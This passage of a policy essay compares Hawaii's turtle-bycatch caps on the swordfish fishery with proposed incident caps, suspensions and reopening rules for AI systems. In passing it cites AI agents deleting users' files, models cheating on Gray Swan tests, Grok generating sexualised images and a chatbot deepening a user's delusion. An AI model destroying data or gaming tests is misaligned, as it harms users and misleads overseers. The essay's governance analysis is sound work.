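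The Council considered an intermediate step for Hawaii too, which would have closed the fishery temporarily when the fleet had used a certain percentage of its cap and reopened it on 1 October. The Council rejected this partly because it could lead to more closures. That is a drawback of graded rules, and the reason to keep the early steps mild.

A company may also accept a restriction instead of fixing the fault. California had Cruise halve its fleet about six weeks before the dragging, which roughly halved the public's exposure but left the fault in every remaining car. Each restriction should therefore have a deadline, after which the next step applies unless the company has shown that it fixed the problem.

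Graded steps do little against very fast harm. At Grok's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, the count would have gone from 14 to 30 in about five seconds. For harm this fast, reaching the lowest limit should switch off the feature.

### What a stop costs the people who use the system

Suppose the agent's incident rate has tripled, to 30 destructive acts a month. Stopping the agent completely for a week would prevent about seven of them and interrupt about 23 million tasks. If each interruption cost the user only one cent on average, the total would be about $233,000, or $33,000 for each destructive act prevented. That might be worth paying to protect hospital records, but not files that users can restore in a minute.

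The comparison changes if an earlier version with the normal rate is available. Falling back to it would prevent about five of the seven acts with little interruption. A full stop would prevent only about two more, at a cost of roughly $100,000 each. The full stop is then hard to justify unless the incidents are severe or the fallback fails.

An average of one cent also hides large differences between users. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails can manage without it for a week, but a blind person who relies on it to read letters may have nobody else to ask, and a clinic may have reorganised its staff around it. The rule could let such users keep a restricted service, but they would remain exposed to whatever caused the suspension. An exemption therefore makes sense only where losing the system would probably harm them more than keeping it.

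Stopping abruptly can be dangerous too. An agent cut off halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and a driverless car can't safely switch off in traffic. Hawaii's crews have to haul in their lines before they leave, because abandoned gear would keep catching turtles. An AI rule should likewise specify which tasks a system may finish, how it should safely halt the others, and how long it may take.

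### When the fallback is unsafe

An earlier model is not necessarily safer. People may have published ways around its safeguards since the company replaced it, and perhaps nobody has tested it with the tools that customers now use. Reverting to it also achieves nothing if the fault lies in the surrounding software, such as a cloud service that lets any agent erase the backups.

Even a fallback that works properly may cause many incidents. If the earlier version of the agent caused 20 destructive acts a month, returning to it would cut the tripled rate by only a third, and the agent would still reach a limit of 17 in about 78% of months. Incidents under the fallback should therefore count toward the same total, as they would after any other change of model.

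A fallback may also be harder to monitor. When a Hawaiian boat has to stop fishing for swordfish, its usual alternative is tuna. Environment Hawai‘i reported that NMFS planned to keep observers on every swordfish trip in 2025 but on only 7% of tuna trips. Tuna boats hook turtles less often because their hooks are deeper, so the switch may still protect turtles. But observers will miss most of the turtle interactions on tuna trips. An older AI model with less complete logs could likewise appear safer than it is.

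The company should choose the fallback before it releases a new version, test it regularly with real customers' tools, and keep its safeguards and logging up to date. If no earlier model passes those tests, the rule should go straight from restriction to a full stop. People then have to do any work that can't wait, and the customer needs to have enough of them available. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who did the work no longer has that fallback, so hospitals should have to show that they can manage without the system before they come to depend on it.

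## Whether a suspension moves the harm elsewhere

*Spillover* is harm that rises elsewhere because a restricted activity moves to other producers or places. When closures stopped Hawaii's boats from fishing for swordfish, importers could still buy from foreign fleets, many of which hooked more turtles for every tonne of fish they landed. If those fleets fished more to meet the demand, the closures may have harmed more turtles than they protected. A commenter on the 2020 rule made this argument to NMFS. An AI company facing suspension could similarly argue that its users would switch to competitors whose systems cause more harm.

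### When a suspension reduces total harm

Suppose a system has an incident rate of *r*. During a suspension, a share *m* of its tasks moves to a substitute with an incident rate of *s*, and nobody does the rest. For each task it stops, the suspension prevents *r* incidents on average and adds *m* × *s*. Total harm therefore falls only if:

m × s < r

A suspension reduces incidents only if the share of work that moves to the substitute is smaller than r / s, where r is the suspended system's number of incidents per task and s is the substitute's. If the substitute causes twice as many incidents per task, less than half of the work can move.

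The invented agent normally causes ten destructive acts in 100 million tasks a month. If a fault triples that rate and the regulator suspends the agent for a month, the suspension prevents 30 destructive acts. If customers then take 60% of the tasks to a rival that causes two destructive acts per 10 million tasks, the rival adds 12, so the total falls by 18. But if the agent had reached its cap by bad luck at its normal rate, the suspension would prevent only 10 acts and still add 12. A suspension can therefore increase harm when it is a false alarm, or when a fairly safe system reached its cap only because it became popular.

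### Three years without Hawaiian swordfish

The main evidence on spillover comes from a closure that predates the caps. After a court ordered a reduction in turtle bycatch, Hawaii's boats could not fish for swordfish from April 2001 to March 2004. Rausser, Hamilton and colleagues (2009) treated this closure as a natural experiment in *Unintended consequences*. The Hawaii Longline Association, an industry group, paid for the research.

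Hawaii had supplied 42% of the US swordfish catch, so the closure should have had a visible effect on the market. But demand was also falling, partly because the Food and Drug Administration warned about mercury in swordfish in 2001. Rausser and colleagues separated the two effects by comparing fresh fish with frozen. Hawaii's boats sold their whole catch fresh, so the closure should have reduced only fresh sales, while the mercury warning should have reduced both. Between 1997–2000 and 2001–2004, fresh consumption fell by 23% and frozen by 24%. Because fresh consumption fell no faster than frozen, the researchers concluded that imports had fully replaced the Hawaiian fish.

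To find out where the replacement came from, they modelled how the supply of fresh imports from six regions responded to prices, fleet movements and the closure, using annual data for 1990 to 2005. Only the Central Eastern Pacific, which includes Panama, passed their tests. It sent the United States about 1,602 tonnes a year more than it would have without the closure, with a 95% confidence interval of 868 to 2,337 tonnes.

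They then used the swordfish tonnage to estimate how many turtles were caught. They divided the tonnage by the average weight of a swordfish, then by the number of fish caught per thousand hooks, to find how many thousand hooks were needed. They multiplied that by the number of turtles caught per thousand hooks. Hawaii's boats, with their old hooks and bait, would have caught about 269 turtles a year while landing 1,602 tonnes. By this calculation the foreign boats caught 3,151, a net increase of 2,882 turtles a year.

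The foreign turtle rate is the weakest part of this estimate. It is a plain average of 17 reported rates. One of them, 16.9 turtles per thousand hooks, came from only nine sets off Costa Rica in 1997, and the next highest was 3.6. Leaving out the Costa Rica rate would cut the estimate from 2,882 turtles to about 1,660. Rausser and colleagues published a range from 59 fewer turtles to 30,680 more. They set every input to its extreme at the same time, so the range is too wide to be a true 95% interval, but it does show how little anyone knew about foreign bycatch.

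### From imports to catches

Imports can rise without anyone catching more fish, because a foreign fleet could send America swordfish that it would otherwise have sold in Europe or Asia. Chan and Pan's 2016 paper, *Spillover Effects of Environmental Regulation for Sea Turtle Protection*, therefore looked at the catches of fleets in the North and Central Pacific.

They fitted a straight line to the foreign catch from 1991 to 2000, which rose by about 617 tonnes a year, and extended it to 2012 to estimate what foreign fleets would have caught anyway. They then compared the foreign catch's departures from that line with the US catch. For each tonne by which the US catch was lower, the foreign catch was 1.01 tonnes higher relative to the line, so displacement appeared to be almost one for one. Their results imply a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 1.8 tonnes, which is too narrow because it treats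 the line as certain although it rests on ten years of data.

Chan and Pan estimated how many turtle interactions the region would have had in 2012 if Hawaii's fleet had made 5,500 sets that year, its old peak, instead of about 1,400. With one-for-one displacement, the total would have fallen from their estimate of 2,270 to 2,010, or by 11%. They did not estimate the number of turtles for the 2001–2004 closure itself. By 2012 Hawaii's boats were using the new hooks and bait, so the result applies to a fleet with a much lower rate of turtle interactions than the one that closed in 2001.

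### Did the closure cause it?

In *The Market Transfer Effect in the Hawaiian Longline Fishery*, Scorse, Richards and King (2017) accept that foreign catches rose during the closure but deny that the closure was the reason. The law group Earthjustice funded an earlier version of their paper, so both sides of this dispute have received money from interested parties.

They trace the extra imports mainly to Spain. Panama exported more than 1,000 tonnes of swordfish to the United States in 2003 and 2004 but caught only about 225 tonnes a year, so they infer that Spanish boats caught most of the exported fish. Spain's fleet was growing for reasons unrelated to Hawaii. It received about $2.4 billion in European and national subsidies between 2000 and 2006 and gained 50 large new vessels, while European shoppers were switching from beef to fish because of mad cow disease.

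Scorse and colleagues also found that Spanish boats caught more in the eastern Pacific after Hawaii's fishery reopened, averaging 8,204 tonnes a year from 2005 to 2013, up from 4,802 during the closure. If the closure had drawn those boats in, their catch should have fallen once it ended. Catches by Taiwan, China and Chile also rose.

This is good evidence that most of the growth had other causes. An earlier memorandum by Chan and Pan (2012) also supports this. Across the whole Pacific, foreign fleets caught about 41,000 tonnes more in the four years from 2001 than in the four years before, while the US catch fell by only about 11,000 tonnes. But the closure of Hawaii's fishery could still have caused some of the growth.

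The critics also make a weaker argument. They point out that Hawaiian and Spanish boats fish different swordfish stocks, and that tagged fish off Chile stayed in the southeast Pacific, so the swordfish that Hawaii left in the water could not have swum to the Spanish boats. This answers only a secondary argument in the 2009 paper. The main argument is that a shortage in America can make it more profitable for Spanish crews to catch more swordfish, whether or not the fish move between the two areas.

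Scorse and colleagues also respond to Chan and Pan. They say that only Taiwan and the Philippines caught more swordfish in the western and central Pacific during the closure. Taiwan's boats caught most of theirs while fishing for tuna, and Filipino fishers mainly used single-hook handlines close to shore, which catch few turtles. The critics are right that a correlation after 2000 doesn't establish a cause, and that a straight line can't account for subsidies or new boats. But Chan and Pan also mapped catches in the waters where Hawaii's fleet had been dominant in 2000, and by 2004 foreign fleets had replaced it there. Scorse and colleagues don't explain this change, which suggests that some foreign boats moved in because Hawaii's fleet had left, although they may have caught less elsewhere.

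The reopening is weaker evidence of spillover than it seems. Chan and Pan note that after Hawaii's boats returned, fresh imports fell by 2,256 tonnes a year, as Rausser and colleagues had predicted. But total US production also fell, so Americans were not replacing imports with more domestic fish. Fresh imports fell by 27% and frozen imports by 28%. By the logic of the 2009 paper, such similar falls suggest that demand was shrinking.

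The government has treated the evidence inconsistently, and its later position fits that evidence better. According to NOAA's summary of *Spillover Effects*, the research supported the 2012 biological opinion, after which the loggerhead cap doubled to 34. By 2020, NMFS had considered both spillover studies and did not find it "reasonably certain" that the Hawaiian fishery changed the number of turtles caught by foreign fleets.

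### How much fishing would have to move

The two spillover studies reach similar conclusions but imply very different rates of foreign bycatch. The 2009 figures imply about 1,970 turtles per 1,000 tonnes of foreign swordfish, while the 2016 scenario implies about 79. The table uses the condition above to show how much of Hawaii's catch could move abroad before a closure increased total turtle bycatch.

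| Hawaii's gear | Turtles per 1,000 tonnes in Hawaii | Break-even share, using the foreign rate from Rausser and colleagues | Break-even share, using the foreign rate from Chan and Pan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old hooks and bait, before the 2001 closure | 168 | 9% | Over 100% |
| New hooks and bait, 2005–2012 | 13 | 0.6% | 16% |

With the lower foreign rate, the 2001 closure would have saved turtles even if all of the lost catch had moved abroad. Catching the 1,602 tonnes there would have harmed about 127 turtles, compared with 269 in Hawaii. But the two rates cover different waters and periods, and Chan and Pan had to assume rates for fleets with no data, so neither is reliable enough to show whether the closure helped or harmed turtles. The claim that it harmed them is therefore unproven, even without the dispute about causation.

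The argument that a closure moves the harm elsewhere is much stronger for closures after 2004. Hawaii's boats then caught so few turtles that a closure could prevent little harm, and a modest shift of fishing abroad would be enough to cancel the benefit. Regulators therefore have more reason to worry about what replaces a suspended system when that system already causes little harm.

But those later closures lasted from a few weeks to about nine months, and none of these studies estimates how much fishing the closures moved elsewhere. Chan and Pan describe the change in foreign fishing between 2001 and 2003 as gradual. Importers can redirect existing fish within days, but fleets need longer to build boats or move to new grounds, so a short closure probably moves less fishing than a long one. Repeated closures may have a larger effect if buyers stop relying on Hawaii altogether.

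The condition also leaves out improvements that a closure may cause. Hawaii's fishery reopened only with gear that greatly reduced its turtle catch. From 2010, the international commission for the western and central Pacific required swordfish longliners to use circle hooks, finfish bait or another approved method. If the closure hastened either change, it may have helped turtles in the long run even if it harmed them at first. Nobody can measure that from these data, but the possibility is a reason not to judge a suspension only by its effects during the weeks it lasts.

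### Where AI users would go

Most people can open another chatbot within minutes. A business with an agent built into its own software needs longer to adapt and retest its tools, unless it already keeps a second provider ready. The share of tasks that moves to other systems will therefore usually be higher for casual use than for embedded systems, and it will grow as a suspension goes on.

Outages could help estimate how many tasks a suspension would move to other providers. When a large provider goes down, a regulator could compare its competitors' traffic with their normal traffic at that hour, and could require them to supply the hourly totals. A two-hour outage would show only the quickest switching, so the same figures would be worth collecting during longer stops, such as the national blocks on Grok.

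The effect of a suspension depends on where the work goes as well as how much of it moves. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. If harmful incidents followed the same ratio in ordinary use, which the tests don't establish, suspending Neon would reduce harm even if all its work moved to Astra. Suspending Astra would reduce harm only if less than a tenth of its work moved to Neon. However, a system that has just reached its cap may have become much worse than its test results, so the regulator should use the system's recent incident rate instead.

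The share of users who switch to another system can be a misleading measure of how much harm moves, because those users are not a random sample. If only 20% of users leave for another image generator, but they made 80% of the abusive images, most of the abuse could move with them. The relevant figure is the share of harmful activity that moves, which is hard to observe in advance. Grok is a more hopeful case, since much of its harm came from how easily anyone on X could alter a stranger's photograph. Many casual users would probably not have looked for a specialist tool, though the most determined users would have.

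Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest substitutes to deal with. By late 2026 the best of them trailed the best hosted models by only months, so for many tasks users would lose little by switching. Nobody can log or recall the copies, so if the harm moved there, the official count would fall to zero and the suspension would look like a complete success. Hawaii's count has the same gap, because it never included turtles hooked by foreign boats.

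Running a capable open-weight model takes hardware and some skill, and many users would rather wait a week or use another hosted service. Open weights weaken the case for suspension most where a few skilled people cause most of the harm, and much less where the harm comes from ordinary customers trusting a faulty agent.

### Keeping the harm from moving

The simplest way to limit spillover is to give users less reason to leave. A full suspension sends all of a company's customers looking for a replacement, but most can stay with the same provider if the company withdraws only an agent's permission to delete files, or restores a safe earlier version.

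Where a full suspension is necessary, the substitutes should be under similar rules. Otherwise the activity can move elsewhere, as it did after Hawaii's 2001 closure, when about 20 of its boats moved to California and kept fishing for swordfish from there. Most returned only after the government banned that kind of fishing on the high seas off the West Coast in 2004, a month after Hawaii reopened. An AI company could similarly move a suspended model to a subsidiary or sell it under another name, so a suspension should cover the model and its close copies wherever the company offers them.

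Each provider in the sector can have its own cap, without a shared count, so that customers who leave a suspended system do not move to one with no limit. But more customers will mean more incidents. A rival agent whose use doubled could reach its cap without becoming any more dangerous, and one suspension could cause another. For a short period after a competitor's suspension, the regulator could judge the receiving system by its incident rate, while keeping a higher fixed total in force to limit the overall harm.

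Providers that take on a suspended system's users could also have a duty to tell the regulator about a surge in use, admit new business customers gradually, and withhold risky permissions until those customers had tested their setup. Providers would lose some sales by taking these steps, just when sales were easiest to make, so a voluntary promise would probably not be enough.

Import rules target foreign suppliers and, judging by the fishery figures, could matter more than anything a regulator does to the domestic fleet. In the 2012 scenarios, expanding Hawaii's fishing to its old peak would have spared 260 turtles a year, while bringing every fleet in the region down to Hawaii's bycatch rate would have spared 1,878. Scorse and colleagues reject the spillover estimates but also favour stronger standards abroad.

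A country could likewise require any hosted AI service sold to its residents to keep complete logs and accept the same kind of cap. It could block services that refused. The rule would also cover companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, since they can keep logs and switch the service off. It would not cover models that people run on their own computers.

A company that wants to avoid suspension has an incentive to claim that its users will switch to a worse system, and it may be right. The rule should require the company to support that claim with switching data and the substitute's incident rate, both gathered before the company nears its cap. Good evidence could justify a rollback or a restriction instead of a full stop, but the company should not be able to keep a failing system online with an unsupported prediction.

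## Reopening, and who may change the limit

A company that can't show its users would go somewhere worse may instead try to get the limit raised. Hawaii's closures were automatic, but people set the limit and kept changing it. Between 2004 and 2020, the loggerhead limit went from 17 to 46, back to 17, up to 34 and back to 17, and then NMFS removed it.

After the cap closures of 2006, 2011 and 2019, the fishery reopened on 1 January without a lawsuit or any other action, because the count went back to zero. Conservation groups sued to close the fishery or lower its caps. The lawsuit that helped to reopen it in 2004 came from the industry.

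### How the caps changed

| When | What changed | What led to it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Swordfish fishing stopped | Conservation groups' lawsuit |
| April 2004 | Fishing resumed, with caps of 17 loggerheads and 16 leatherbacks | The industry's lawsuit, and trials of new hooks and bait |
| January 2010 | The loggerhead cap rose to 46 | A new NMFS rule |
| Early 2011 | The loggerhead cap returned to 17 | Settlement with conservation groups |
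| November 2012 | The caps rose to 34 loggerheads and 26 leatherbacks | A new biological opinion |
| May 2018 | The fishery closed until the end of the year, and the loggerhead cap was to return to 17 | An appeal court ruling and a settlement |
| September 2020 | The loggerhead cap ended, and the leatherback cap fell to 16 | A new biological opinion and a Council proposal |

NMFS made the 2001 closure a regulation in 2002. The Hawaii Longline Association challenged it in Washington, and in August 2003 a federal judge threw out the regulation and the biological opinion behind it. The judge delayed the ruling's effect until 1 April 2004 so that NMFS could write replacement rules. Those rules included the caps, so the caps began as a condition of reopening the fishery.

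The increase to 46 lasted about a year. Conservation groups sued, and in January 2011 a court approved a settlement that restored the limit of 17 while NMFS prepared a new biological opinion. The Hawaii Longline Association objected that the agency and its opponents were changing a regulation without the public process required to make one. It lost on appeal, but its complaint has some merit, since the boats had to follow a limit that others had negotiated. The higher limit made no practical difference, because the fleet hooked only seven loggerheads in 2010.

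In January 2012 the new opinion allowed for 34 loggerheads and 26 leatherbacks a year, and the National Marine Fisheries Service (NMFS) raised the caps to match. Conservation groups sued again. According to NMFS, a district court ruled for the agency on every claim in 2013, but the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals partly reversed that decision on 27 December 2017. It upheld the agency's finding on leatherbacks but ruled that the finding on loggerheads was arbitrary and capricious, meaning the agency had not reasonably justified it.

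Dawson (2018) reported in *Court Orders Closure of Swordfish Fishery to Protect Loggerhead Turtles* that the judges split 2–1. NMFS's own scientific evidence pointed to a steep decline in loggerheads, yet the agency concluded that the fishery would not jeopardise them. The majority held that NMFS had not adequately explained how that conclusion fitted the evidence. It did not decide that 34 turtles were too many or that 17 was the right number, so NMFS could in principle have set the limit at 34 again with a better explanation.

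Michael Tosatto, who ran the agency's regional office, at first defended its position, telling Environment Hawai‘i that the loggerhead population was growing strongly and that NMFS was ready to address the deficiencies. NMFS and the Hawaii Longline Association then settled. The settlement closed the fishery for the rest of 2018, restored the cap of 17, and barred NMFS from raising the cap without a new biological opinion. The court order also cancelled the loggerhead part of the old opinion, and NMFS could not authorise fishing without a valid opinion.

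The disputed increase had been in force for five and a half years by then. In that time the fleet hooked more than 17 loggerheads in two years, with 21 in 2017 and 33 in 2018. A cap of 17 would have prevented about 20 of those catches, or roughly three deaths at the Council's estimate that 16% of hooked loggerheads die. The slow court case therefore did little harm to loggerheads. A court case that slow would be a much worse way to correct a cap on AI incidents, because companies replace their models within months and some harms accumulate within days.

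### Removing the loggerhead cap

NMFS completed its new opinion in June 2019, almost 14 months after the settlement. This freed the agency to raise the cap, and in 2020 it removed the cap. It explained in the Federal Register that the caps were first meant to control the fishery while it learned how well the new hooks and bait worked. In 2004 the best forecasts showed loggerheads declining, but by 2020 NMFS estimated that there were about 340,000 and that their number was growing by 2.3% a year. It expected the fleet to hook an average of 15.6 a year without a cap, and it pointed out that the Endangered Species Act does not require caps.

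The agency also modeled the fishery's effect on the turtle population. Its scientists predicted how many turtles the boats would hook, then used nest counts to project the population with and without the fishery's catch. For loggerheads, the two projections did not discernibly differ.

Commenters objected that NMFS finished this last step too late, in March 2020, nine months after issuing the opinion the step was supposed to inform. They also accused the agency of repeating an approach the Ninth Circuit had rejected, by reporting the share of turtles the fishery would kill instead of how those deaths would affect the species. NMFS replied that it had examined the effect on several groups within each species, and on populations reduced to a half, a quarter and an eighth of their present size. It conceded that it had misapplied a method for measuring how much individual animals contribute to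 a population, and had made a mathematical mistake in doing so, but maintained that its conclusion on leatherbacks did not depend on that method.

NMFS's use of the model was a little too convenient. The agency justified not waiting for the model by arguing that the turtle data were too poor for such models to be reliable, then cited the finished model as confirmation. The loggerhead projection relied on nests at three Japanese beaches that represent about half the population. With data this limited, a model can easily miss a real effect.

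Simple arithmetic supports the agency better. At 15.6 interactions a year, two or three loggerheads would die, while a population of 340,000 growing at 2.3% a year adds almost 8,000. The estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the Hawaiian fleet to affect the species much.

But this is an argument for a higher cap, not for removing the cap. A cap of 60, for example, would not have closed the fishery in any year on record, and it would still have limited the damage if the forecasts were badly wrong. The forecasts were too low for 2023, when the total of 49 required NMFS to reopen its biological opinion but not to close the fishery.

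The fleet had hooked 13 loggerheads by 8 September 2020, four short of the cap. New federal rules normally take effect 30 days after publication, but NMFS waived the delay and removed the cap on 17 September. It cited the count, arguing that the fleet would otherwise probably exceed the cap before the October season and close needlessly.

That forecast looks exaggerated. If the fleet had kept hooking loggerheads at its average pace for the year, it would have had about a 14% chance of reaching the limit of 17 before a 30-day delay ended in mid-October. The chance of reaching it by the end of December was about 84%, so removing the cap probably prevented a closure. NMFS had proposed the change in February, well before the count was close to the limit, so it would be unfair to say that it invented the policy to rescue the season. Still, anyone who saw the limit removed when the count was 13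 out of 17 had reason to wonder whether the next one would stay in place.

### The effort to remove the leatherback cap

NMFS treated leatherbacks differently because their population was falling by about 6% a year. It set the cap at 16, below the 21 interactions the biological opinion allowed for. In its model, leatherbacks died out around 2110 with the fishery and around 2115 without it. NMFS attributed the five-year gap to the model's unrealistic assumption of a constant catch.

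President Trump signed an order in April 2025 to reduce burdens on American fishing, and the Council responded that September by asking NMFS to drop the leatherback cap. Sword and Simonds argued that the caps were meant for the years when NMFS was still gathering information. That is a fair account of the caps in 2004, but NMFS required the leatherback cap again in 2019 after reviewing fifteen years of results.

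They also wrote that the fishery had reached the current limit of 16 only once, which leaves out 2014, when the cap was higher. Either way, a single 44-day closure over leatherbacks is a modest burden, unless the threat of closure keeps boats and buyers away. They noted that crews released every leatherback alive, but that is weak evidence of how many died later.

Their best argument is that a closure running to 31 December can cut short one swordfish season and delay the next, because the season starts in the autumn and peaks in the spring. NMFS could fix this without removing the cap by starting the count in July. A closure would then usually end one season without delaying the next.

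The Western Pacific Regional Fishery Management Council (2026) reaffirmed its requests in March. In July, Eugenio Piñeiro Soler, who heads NOAA Fisheries, put one of them, removing the leatherback cap, on a list of priority actions. In *Reducing Burdens on Domestic Fishing and Increasing Production*, Piñeiro Soler (2026) added that some of these priorities might involve other laws, and that the agency would work with the councils on how to proceed. In its official announcement, NOAA Fisheries (2026) was vaguer and promised only to consider changes "consistent with the Endangered Species Act". The agency then sent its priorities to each council (NOAA Fisheries, *Letters to Fishery Management Councils*, 2026).

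Inside Climate News' *NOAA's New Priorities Put Profits Ahead of Marine Protections* described NOAA's letters as directing the councils to dismantle restrictions. The agency does want that, but a letter cannot repeal a regulation. Andrea Treece, a lawyer at Earthjustice, told the outlet that NOAA has no authority to override the councils' process. In this case the Council had asked for the change first, so the legal obstacles matter more than any disagreement between the Council and NOAA.

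The main obstacle to changing the cap is that it is also a condition of the 2019 biological opinion. The fleet is legally protected when it hooks a leatherback only if NMFS carries out the opinion's conditions, so the agency has to revise both the opinion and the regulation. *WestPac meeting to take up commercial fishing prohibitions including at Rose Atoll* (Samoa News, 2026) gives the agenda for the Council's meeting of 15–17 September. The four preliminary options were to keep the present rules, drop the penalty for a second breach of the trip limits, drop the trip limits entirely, or remove the cap. The Council was due to consider the scope of a change at that meeting, not to take a final vote. The cap of 16 stays in force until NMFS completes the later steps.

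It could still matter in 2026. NOAA Fisheries' published count of hooked leatherbacks stood at 8 on 27 May, and the fleet had averaged 10 a year from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, the fleet would have about a one in four chance of reaching 16 by the end of the year.

### How companies change their own limits

AI companies can change their stopping rules much faster than NMFS can change a cap, because the company that must obey the rule also writes it. In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its safeguards. Outside assessors were still asking for an explicit threshold in 2025, and in its 2026 revision Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally.

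Anthropic had also changed a requirement shortly before having to meet it. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, it narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic may have had good technical reasons, since stopping a skilled employee from stealing a model is very hard. But outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the change fixed a mistake or just suited the company, and NMFS's timing in 2020 had raised the same problem.

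OpenAI's framework of April 2025 required the company to halt development of a model that reached the highest risk level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. That clause makes the spillover argument part of the rule and lets OpenAI judge whether the argument holds.

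In 2026 OpenAI tightened some of its rules for research, adding the 30-minute deadline for serious alerts and the automatic stop for training jobs that reach the internet. These changes are improvements, but OpenAI is free to withdraw them.

A company may revise its own rule in good faith. It often knows more than anyone else about what the rule gets wrong, and Karnofsky's account of how a burdensome threshold distorts measurement is a serious reason to change one. But the people who would have to stop can't easily tell a mistaken limit from an inconvenient one, and they alone decide whether to change it.

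### Who could enforce a limit from outside

California's SB 53 gives the state some power to enforce these promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the state can enforce a pause clause only until the developer removes it.

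The attorney general is also the only one who can seek those penalties. In Hawaii, private groups brought the cases that lowered the loggerhead cap in 2011 and 2018, both times against the agency that was supposed to protect the turtles. Under an AI law that leaves enforcement to one official, private groups could not sue if that official decided not to act. The fishing industry understands the importance of such suits, and Sword and Simonds's list of requests includes changing the part of the Endangered Species Act that lets citizens sue, in order to reduce the "litigation risk" to American fisheries.

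The EU AI Act goes further than SB 53, since it allows the European Commission to require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. But this power isn't triggered automatically, because the Commission has to decide to use it.

The closest AI equivalent to Hawaii's arrangement is a permit. After California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, any driverless trip by the company was unlawful. Likewise, after a closure in Hawaii's fishery, setting a line for swordfish is an offence even if no turtle is harmed. A law could attach an incident cap to an AI system's permit, so that the right to operate the system lapses when the count reaches the cap. Most AI products don't need a permit, so for those a law could make it an offence to keep a system running after it reaches its cap.

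### Changing the number without rescuing the system

A limit has to be open to change, because the first number will usually be a guess. The danger is that someone will raise it for a system that is about to reach it. The simplest protection is to delay every increase until the next counting period but let reductions take effect at once. Under that rule, NMFS could have removed the loggerhead cap from 1 January 2021, and the old cap would still have applied to the whole 2020 count.

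This would sometimes force a pointless stop. In NMFS's view of the science, closing the fishery in the autumn of 2020 would have been pointless. The drawback is smaller for an AI system with a monthly count, because a justified increase would never wait more than a few weeks. Over a full year, the delay could be unreasonable for a product whose use had tripled, so a drafter who wants an annual cap should probably allow one scheduled mid-year review.

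An increase should also depend on new evidence. The 2018 settlement required a new biological opinion before NMFS could raise the limit above 17. This safeguard was weak because NMFS both wrote the opinion and decided how to act on it, while its leadership was under instructions to promote the catch. For AI, the operator could apply for a higher limit and supply the data, but a separate body should assess the application and the data and publish its reasoning before the regulator decides. Under the standard the Ninth Circuit applied to loggerheads, the regulator would then have to explain any gap between the evidence and the new limit.

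People who bear the harm need a quick way to challenge the decision. The lawsuit over the 2012 caps took more than five years to overturn one of them. A drafter can do little to speed up ordinary courts, but could give a specialised tribunal a few weeks to rule on a disputed increase and keep the old limit in force until it rules.

### Coming back on a fixed date

Under Hawaii's simple reopening rule, the fishery reopened on 1 January whether or not anyone knew why it had closed. Boat operators and buyers could plan around the date, the agency could not prolong a closure, and nobody had to argue that reopening was safe.

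This sometimes worked well. After the leatherback closure of 2011, the fleet hooked only seven leatherbacks in 2012. But it failed badly after 2018. No one had explained the surge in loggerheads, and when the boats returned in January 2019 with the same gear, they reached the cap of 17 in eleven weeks.

Reopening on a fixed date suits a hazard that passes by itself, as an unusual ocean current might, but a fault in a model's weights will still be there when the suspension ends. Suppose the invented agent from the earlier examples, which normally causes ten destructive acts a month, returns from a suspension with its rate still tripled. It will typically reach 17 acts again in about 17 days, so the suspension will only have interrupted the harm.

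Tying the reopening date to the calendar also makes the length of a suspension depend on when a system reaches its cap. Under an annual cap, a system stopped on 30 December would be off for two days, while one stopped in March would be off for nine months. A minimum suspension that runs from the day of the stop avoids this problem.

### Coming back after a proven repair

The alternative is to keep the system off until the operator shows that it has fixed the problem. The long closure before 2004 ended roughly this way, since the boats came back with the new hooks and bait. No closure under the caps led to a comparable improvement.

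Requiring a repair before reopening assumes that a fault caused the suspension. Suppose a fault triples the agent's incident rate in one month out of 20. The agent will almost always reach 17 incidents in that month, but it will also reach 17 by chance in 2.7% of the normal months, so about a third of its suspensions would not be caused by a fault. If the rule always required a repair, companies would sometimes have nothing to repair, and less honest ones would claim to have fixed something.

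The operator may also fail to find a cause that exists. Two years after the 2018 closure, scientists still had only an unproven theory to explain the rise in loggerheads. An open-ended requirement can also keep a system off for good, as happened with Cruise's driverless service. Perhaps the service should not have returned, but a company facing such a requirement can't know how much more work it must do to reopen.

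A better test measures the incident rate and ignores the explanation. The agent could return for a trial of 40 million tasks, about 12 days of its normal traffic, during which a person must approve every deletion. Reviewers would count the destructive commands it attempts, which should be about four at its normal rate and about 12 at the tripled rate. If the agent passes with six or fewer, one with the normal rate would pass 89% of the time and one with the tripled rate 5% of the time. Neither would destroy anything as long as the people approving deletions catch the destructive commands.

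The trial has to use real work or something very close to it. OpenAI's method of replaying situations in which a model had already misbehaved is useful for confirming a particular fix, but a company can pass such a test by training against the known cases. Harms that no one can intercept, such as a chatbot slowly deepening a user's delusion, are also hard to test safely. Trials for these harms need a small group of consenting users and much closer monitoring, and a shorter trial will provide less evidence.

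### Coming back after an independent review

Someone has to judge whether a suspended system has met the conditions for restarting. In every OpenAI pause of 2026, the company set those conditions and decided for itself when it had met them. It may have judged correctly each time, but it was losing money and research time during each pause.

An independent reviewer removes that conflict but introduces others. A reviewer that the company pays may want to be hired again. A public official may be too cautious, because officials are likely to be blamed if a restarted system hurts someone, but not if it stays off a month longer than necessary. An official whose superiors want the industry to grow may be too lenient. Reviewers also depend on the company for logs and access to the model, and a company that hid incidents before the suspension may hide them afterwards.

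Reviews can also be slow. NMFS needed almost 14 months for its 2019 opinion, and the fishery was closed for part of that time under a cap that the agency later called unnecessary. A deadline helps only if the rule also specifies what happens when the reviewer misses it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company's request for reconsideration fails if the government does not answer within five days. That is the right default for a system that might kill people, but for an agent that deletes recoverable files, it would let a slow regulator end the product without making a decision.

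For harms of that milder kind, the three approaches work better together. The system would stay off for a short minimum period, perhaps a week, while the company looked for a cause. The company could then start a restricted trial like the one above without having to prove that it had fixed the problem. An independent reviewer would check the count from the trial and have two weeks to object with reasons. If the reviewer did not object, the system would return with a lower provisional cap for its first few months.

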